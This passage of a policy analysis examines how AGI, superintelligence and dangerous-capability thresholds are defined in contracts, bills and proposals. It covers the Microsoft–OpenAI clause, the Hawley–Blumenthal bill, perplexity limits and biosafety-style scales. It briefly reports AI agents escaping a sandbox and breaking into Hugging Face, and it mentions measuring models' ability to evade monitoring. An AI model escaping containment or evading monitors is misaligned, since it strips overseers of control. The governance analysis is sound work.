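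That shareholding, roughly 27 percent, also reduced the conflict over the definition. If a finding of AGI had ended the revenue payments, OpenAI would have kept the money, and Microsoft would have owned about 27 cents of each dollar through its shares. Microsoft still had a good reason to prefer a narrow reading of AGI, but a weaker one than a partner with no shares would have had.

The panel was an improvement on a board judging its own company's achievement. But OpenAI still controlled the timing, because the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. The announcement did not explain who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see, or which definition they would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition "remains the same", again without giving it (OpenAI, 2026).

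Two months later, the companies made the question largely irrelevant by amending their agreement. Under the amendment, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. In exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

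Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as ending the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. They are probably right, although Microsoft's short announcement doesn't mention AGI or the rights to research methods, which had also depended on the panel. OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, so nobody found out how well a board decision, a profit forecast or a panel would have worked in a real case.

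### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a programme for testing advanced AI, partly in classified conditions. It defines both "advanced artificial intelligence system" and "artificial superintelligence", but attaches legal duties only to the first.

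An advanced system is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in California's law. The definition would exclude GPT-4, which used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by outside estimates. It would also exclude DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, based on its published size and training data. It would include Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, by Epoch AI's estimates, and it would almost certainly include the leading models of late 2026.

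The bill has no revenue test, so it would cover well-funded start-ups without customers, which are exempt from most of California's law. It would also cover a company that "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but it does not define "substantially". Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that deployed a system without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, whereas California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

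The bill is milder in one respect than its fines suggest, because it doesn't require a model to pass any test before release. It bans deployment only by developers who don't cooperate, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test.

To count as superintelligence, an AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
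- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, with unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second item sets a surprisingly low bar for superintelligence, since most writers would use "AGI" for a system that only matches people and "superintelligence" for one that far surpasses them. The third item contains so many hedges ("potentially", "could plausibly") that it is hard to say which systems it excludes.

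An official who wanted to find that superintelligence existed in 2026 could have cited some evidence. OpenAI's models had reportedly worked alone for days when they broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had concluded that AI was plausibly helping to double the pace of its research. A sceptic could reply that bypassing a control is different from a model rewriting itself, and that no model yet matched people in most domains. The text doesn't make clear which of them is right.

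For now, no fine or ban depends on whether a system counts as superintelligence. The term defines the subject of an Energy Department study, in which officials would assess whether systems could reach superintelligence and, if it seemed likely to arise, propose options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". A loose definition does less damage in a research brief than in a penalty clause, and a broad one might even help here by getting officials to start planning early.

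The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is looser still, since it includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that answers in French after its operator has told it to use English. The programme would collect data on how likely such incidents are, so this wording could make serious cases hard to find among ordinary faults.

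In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that wants much stricter limits on AI, welcomed the bill as an "exciting step" with a handful of small problems. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. Unless it passes, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

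### Two attempts to make the terms testable

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes rating AI systems on performance and generality instead of debating a single threshold for general intelligence. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system reaches a level only if it performs that well on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

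In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and found no general system that was Competent. It reserved the term "artificial superintelligence" for general systems at the Superhuman level. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would apply that term three levels lower, at Competent, if its word "match" refers to a typical skilled person.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a scale that governments could use to regulate AI, based on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, and GPT-4 only in generality. Both kinds of system can be useful and fairly easy to control. Aguirre worries about systems that combine all three strengths because they could replace people instead of assisting them, and he would place stricter requirements on them.

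| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Rules that depend on the risk and the use |
| Two | Register with a national authority | Independent audits, and a safety case that the authority approves |
| All three | Get the authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A stricter safety case, which must also cover control of the system and an off switch that nobody can remove |

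He adds a compute cap to these duties. Governments would prohibit any system that used more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training, or more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in use, until they agreed internationally to lift the cap.

Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical for hacking in September 2026, is a good test of both schemes. It can carry out long attacks without a person guiding each step, so it is strong in autonomy. It is at least as general as GPT-4. Aguirre counts a model as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, does so across a broad range. He thought OpenAI's much older o3 already met this standard. Astra would therefore be strong in all three, and OpenAI would have needed permission to train it. If its training exceeded 10<sup>27</sup> operations, Aguirre's cap would have prohibited it.

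Astra's rating on the DeepMind scale is less obvious and depends much more on its weaknesses. Suppose Astra reaches the 50th percentile on 70 of the 100 mental tasks on an assessor's list, and the 90th percentile on 40. It would be Competent but not Expert, because it reaches the 90th percentile on fewer than half of the tasks. Aguirre could reasonably count expert performance on 40 varied tasks as a broad range, and poor results on the other 60 would not change his answer.

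The two schemes also differ over autonomy. Morris and colleagues rate it separately from performance because they see it as partly a choice about how to use a system. If OpenAI sold Astra only as an adviser that never acted, its performance level would not change. Aguirre counts what a system could easily be made to do, so his rules would still cover a restricted product, but they would impose lighter duties for one that could not easily be made to work alone.

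Neither scheme provides a reliable way to decide whether a nearly general model is general enough. If a second assessor added 60 tasks at which Astra is poor, such as learning a trade over several months, the share of tasks on which it reaches the 50th percentile would fall from 70 percent to 44 percent, and it would drop to Emerging even though the model had not changed. Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks open, expecting it to need continual revision. Aguirre looks for a wide scope, success at tasks outside a model's specific training and an ability to learn new ones, but gives no number for any of these.

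Under Aguirre's rules, a developer would have a strong reason to avoid having its model classified as general. It could, for instance, present the model as a specialist in programming and register it instead of seeking permission to train it. But a model that can write and run programs can use them to do a great deal of other work. Someone outside the company would have to choose the tasks that test for generality, decide how many a model must do to count as general, and say who has the burden of proof when the result is close.

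### Whether such terms are too vague for law

Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025, according to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, which cites Fortune. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that dismissing the term was a way to "steer clear of regulation" while building ever more powerful models. Both could be right, since a term can be useless as a measure and still refer to what most needs measuring.

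The history of the Microsoft contract supports Altman. Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried using a board, a profit forecast and a panel to determine whether AGI had arrived, then replaced the concept with dates and a cap. A legislature using the same words would probably not do better. Courts can apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" because they have had centuries of accident cases to work out what the words require. But there may be only one important dispute about whether the first AGI has arrived, and a ruling two years later would be of little use.

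Microsoft and OpenAI could replace the general-intelligence trigger in their contract with dates because they needed predictable income and access. A safety rule can't rely on dates, because nobody knows in which year a dangerous system will appear. A duty that began in 2032 regardless of technical progress would protect people only by luck.

Narrow thresholds are easier to test, and they suit dangers that people can describe in advance. But a very general model could fall just short of every threshold. It might help a novice with a weapon slightly less than "significantly", need occasional help with a cyberattack, and do most, but not all, of a researcher's job. The same model might also be good at hiring people, moving money and persuading officials. It might not cross any company's threshold, yet its combined abilities could make it more dangerous than a model that crossed one threshold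 and could do nothing else.

This is a good argument for examining very general models closely, but a weaker one for banning them because of the label alone. Most of what makes a model general also makes it useful, and an office assistant that is Competent at nearly everything may pose no serious threat. Misclassifying a model also does less harm when the duty is light. A developer wrongly told to register a model and submit it for testing loses some time and secrecy, but a mistaken ban on training would deprive it of the product entirely. The broader and less certain the term, the lighter the duty attached to it should probably be, at least until assessors can agree on a list of tasks.

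Aguirre would object that a light duty may come too late, because a system strong in all three respects might be beyond control before testing is finished. If he is right, a rough threshold set too early is better than an exact one set too late, and a government would have to accept stopping some harmless systems. The disagreement is then mostly about how likely such a loss of control is, which a better definition of AGI would not settle.

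## Proposals for who should define dangerous capabilities

By the end of 2026, people who agreed that AI needed capability thresholds still disagreed about who should write them. Some wanted each company to write its own, some wanted companies to agree on shared limits, and others wanted governments or international groups of scientists to write them.

### Each company for itself

The main argument for letting companies define dangerous capabilities is that they know more about their newest models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The newest scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model, on the company's own measure of overall capability, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. A legislator drafting a threshold that autumn would have been working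 from models at least one step behind Anthropic's newest. A company's staff see a new ability first and can rewrite a threshold within weeks.

Companies have also done much of the work that a regulator would build on. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat simulations in which novices attempt mock versions of the main steps in a biological attack, with and without a model, so that evaluators can measure how much the model raises their success rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Governments have published much less about capability thresholds. The EU and California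 left them to developers, and the American threshold for hacking is classified.

The main objection is that a company gains by setting the threshold high. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes company policies as "self-authored and self-enforced" and warns that competition may lead developers to compromise on safety. This can happen even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose that delaying a model's release for three more months of safety work would cost the company $300 million and avoid an added 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The delay would prevent $1 billion in expected damage, so it looks worthwhile for society. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss from the disaster is at most $100 million. Managers who counted only the company's money would release the model now, and would prefer a threshold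 that allowed it.

This calculation leaves out the benefits of early release to customers, which the company also doesn't fully capture. If the model would help researchers find a drug three months sooner, delaying it harms patients. The public will blame a regulator for a disaster but rarely for a medicine that arrived late, so a regulator could easily set the threshold too low. That is probably the best argument for company control, along with the fact that companies sometimes act against their immediate interests. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview though no threshold required it to, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical though a stricter reading of its own wording would have allowed a lower rating. But both companies were among the leaders. A developer struggling to catch up has more to gain from a high threshold, and if each company sets its own, that developer doesn't have to match its competitors'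 restraint.

### A limit that companies share

If competition pushes thresholds up, competitors could agree on a common one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants common rules so that careful developers don't fall behind. It says it already faced "a real competitive cost" in September, when it suspended work on its strongest models because an AI agent had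 escaped from a sandbox.

To measure progress towards a limit, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came. Here are two models reading the same four tokens:

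| | Probability given to each actual token | Surprise at each token | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 2.8 |
| Stronger model | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2<sup>1</sup> = 2 |

A model's surprise at a token is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the probability the model gave that token. Researchers usually report the average surprise, called log-perplexity or loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. "Pretraining loss" is the loss of a model that has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit would be a level that developers promise not to go below.

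According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5's log perplexity at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

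METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that this decline sped up from about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026 to 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, leaving rival companies little time to negotiate a limit.

Loss has an advantage over training compute as a yardstick because it reflects improvements in algorithms, which compute misses. It has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

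Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The figures below come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply.

The first drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A loss limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

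Second, the measure is easy to game. Kaplan believes a developer could, with almost no effort, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Developers could also find better ways to train while they waited, so capability might jump as soon as the limit loosened.

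Scores are also hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 30. One divides the passage into 30 tokens and scores 1.0 per token. The other divides it into 24 longer tokens and scores 1.25, so it looks weaker. Evaluators could correct this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also need every company to use the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own code. Anthropic used different data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A common text would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it, and companies would probably not trust a competitor to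 keep it.

Even a perfectly measured loss would not show whether a model was dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Loss might work as an early signal that a model should be tested more closely, much as compute does in the EU, but a company would still need separate thresholds for biology and hacking.

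Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to agree on. METR had studied the research speedup inside Anthropic that autumn, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes saw the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is a little harsh, since tying the first limit to monitoring at least gives negotiators a starting point. The larger problem is that a voluntary limit doesn't restrain a company that refuses to join, and each member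 has a reason to leave once a rival does. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also need protection from antitrust law. Government involvement would make all of these problems easier to solve.

### Governments

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons argued in *Guardrails for growth* that the amount of risk society accepts is a political decision. The committee said such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, listing first the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Britain also has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a release. The country's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, and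 the committee pointed out that this doesn't guarantee anyone will act if the institute and a company reach different conclusions about a model.

Defining acceptable harm first would give a government a clear role without requiring it to know more about models than their developers do. Specialists could then estimate the level of capability at which harm would reach that limit, for instance with the expected-harm calculation that Anterola and colleagues tried for hacking. If ministers decided how much added damage from cyberattacks was tolerable in a year, a developer could no longer define "severe" to suit itself.

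The main weakness is Britain's limited reach. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep an unsafe model off its own market, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. The committee is therefore collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure an international convention on AI safety.

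Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) accepts a much larger role for government than most companies had accepted. Microsoft wants compulsory government testing of models that define the frontier before they are released, with governments "retaining authority over requirements, oversight, and consequential decisions". For AI that does AI research, it proposes limits that tighten as the systems become more autonomous and capable.

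It also recommends that legislators prepare for other abilities that might become "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making". The law would give governments powers in advance, starting with the power to demand information and testing. If those measures proved insufficient, a government could restrict access to computing power or permit stronger public control.

Someone still has to write the definitions that the proposal depends on. Microsoft is most concerned about AI that builds ever more capable successors "without meaningful human oversight", but a company might claim that a token approval counts as oversight, as it might under California's proposed cap. Microsoft also wants governments to build on industry's existing practices and involve industry experts from the start. Officials would need that help, but companies could end up writing the first draft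 of the definitions. Microsoft could also afford compulsory testing more easily than a start-up could, although limiting the tests to models at the true frontier would reduce that advantage.

The strongest objection to government control is that officials can define danger badly or unfairly. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that set no standard other companies could apply. A government can also keep its definition secret, as the United States does for hacking, or change it to favour a company it likes. A government can sue or investigate a company that overstates its safety, but only courts and elections can correct an arbitrary government, and both are slow. The British committee's emphasis on Parliament partly addresses this problem.

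### A definition that moves

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that worries about unnecessary rules for harmless models, wants Congress to have a technical agency, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define "frontier model." The agency would consult industry, base the definition on the abilities relevant to the dangers in question, and update it regularly. The think tank sees no strong technical basis for the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that several American laws and bills use. When the Biden administration introduced that threshold in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have crossed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

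Evidence emerged in December that the threshold might also be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run, and in many cases much less, as 机器之心 reported. These included models that advanced the frontier. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so McCandlish's figure doesn't establish that any particular model is outside the state's law. But it suggests that a threshold meant to identify the most capable models could miss some of them.

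An agency could fix this faster than a legislature, and a definition based on ability would treat two equally capable models alike. But the Center for Data Innovation also wants the category to stay fairly small. Suppose five models could help a novice with a weapon in 2026 and a hundred could do so in 2028. A definition based on danger should cover all hundred, while one that tracks the most advanced models might cover only the best five.

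The August 2026 proposal also assumes a stable and fairly independent agency, but the administration has since changed the centre's name and reporting line.

### Would a scale like those for reactors and pathogens work?

Another proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have US agencies set a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on nuclear and biosafety levels. A common scale would address inconsistencies between the existing frameworks, in which a model must be far more capable to be rated "Critical" at OpenAI than at Microsoft. Anthropic had already modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, as tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025) notes.

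| | Biosafety levels 1 to 4 | US Department of Energy hazard categories 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scale | The Centers for Disease Control and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | The department, for its own nuclear facilities |
| What it classifies | The containment that laboratory work needs | Facilities, by how far serious harm from a release could spread |
| How long it took | The disease centre introduced ascending levels of containment in 1974, and the two agencies published the standard manual in 1984 | The department published its standard in 1992, half a century after the first reactor, and made it binding through a rule in 2001 |
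| Who applies it | Mostly the laboratory's own institution, after a risk assessment | The contractor running the facility, with the department's approval |

Both scales give the people doing the dangerous work a role. Laboratories assess much of their own work, and the Energy Department wrote the categories for facilities it owned. This is some support for giving AI companies a role too. But the agencies defined the levels, so a laboratory can't move a pathogen to a lower level by rewriting the definition. The agencies also weren't competing to sell what they classified.

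The nuclear scale relies on measurements that don't exist for AI. Under the 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 were enough to put a facility in the lowest hazard category. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a gram is equally radioactive whoever owns it. A model's measured ability can change a great deal with its tools and token budget, and a developer may find a better way to use the model months after release.

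The timing also differs. A nuclear facility's operator knows how much material it plans to hold, so it can work out the category before starting. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which draws on nuclear power and aviation, recommends that AI developers also do much of their risk management before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. Developers can plan safeguards that early, but they can only forecast which abilities the model will have.

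Biosafety levels are a closer fit because they depend on the work as well as the organism. A laboratory may handle routine blood samples containing HIV at level 2, but generally needs level 3 practices to grow the virus in large, concentrated amounts. An AI scale could give the same model a lower level as a chatbot and a higher one as an agent that can run programs on outside computers. Each level would specify the safeguards, so companies would not have to devise their own.

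The comparison with biosafety levels fails once a model is released. Biosafety levels are meant to keep a pathogen inside a laboratory, whereas a company earns money by giving millions of people access to its model. If it publishes the model weights, nobody can contain them again. An AI scale would therefore need to cover release and customer access, on which the biosafety manual has little guidance. It would also have to be ready much sooner. The manual came ten years after the first biosafety classification, and as of December 2026 every model in these disputes is less than ten years old.

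Biologists agreed quickly on provisional safety levels for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the US government later revised them. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks. The NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment in June 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that much of the work was safer than people had feared. But the NIH enforced the guidelines mainly through its research funding, and private companies that didn't take its money followed them voluntarily. This kind of enforcement would probably have little effect on the leading AI developers, which are private companies with plenty of other funding.

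### Scientists and the idea of red lines

The closest AI equivalent to Asilomar is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly seek power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross the other lines.

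At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists proposed an international body to coordinate national AI safety authorities. Governments would agree on minimum precautions, including model registration and tripwires that would trigger action. Scientists from several countries have less to gain from a high threshold than a company does. A definition that both Chinese and American researchers accept would also be harder to dismiss as a trade weapon.

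But scientists have no power to enforce a red line. Their red line on hacking prohibits systems that can, without human help, carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. On OpenAI's own evidence, Astra had almost certainly crossed that line by September 2026, and the company then planned to release it with safeguards. That decision may have been reasonable, since banning the ability itself would also keep defenders from using it. But it suggests that developers were not prepared to stop at the line scientists had drawn. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI can't set a binding threshold either, because its mandate is to produce policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" reports.

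The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more graduated framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. Its yellow lines are early warnings, and its red lines mark intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. Crossing the yellow line requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and crossing the red line requires suspending development, release or both. The yellow line works much like Google's alert thresholds, but its consequences are clearer, because Google's staff may respond to an alert by adjusting the threshold.

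The laboratory considers what a model can do, where it will be used, and who might pose a threat. The same model could therefore be in different zones in a closed research setting and on the open internet. This approach reflects real risk more closely than a test score does, but it gives assessors more to disagree about.

When the Shanghai laboratory tested leading models in July 2025, it found none past any red line, and none past the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which OpenAI had stopped tracking three months earlier. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. The laboratory is not independent, because it develops large models of its own. Before another country or company could rely on its lines, someone who doesn't sell models or need to please a government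 would have to repeat the tests.
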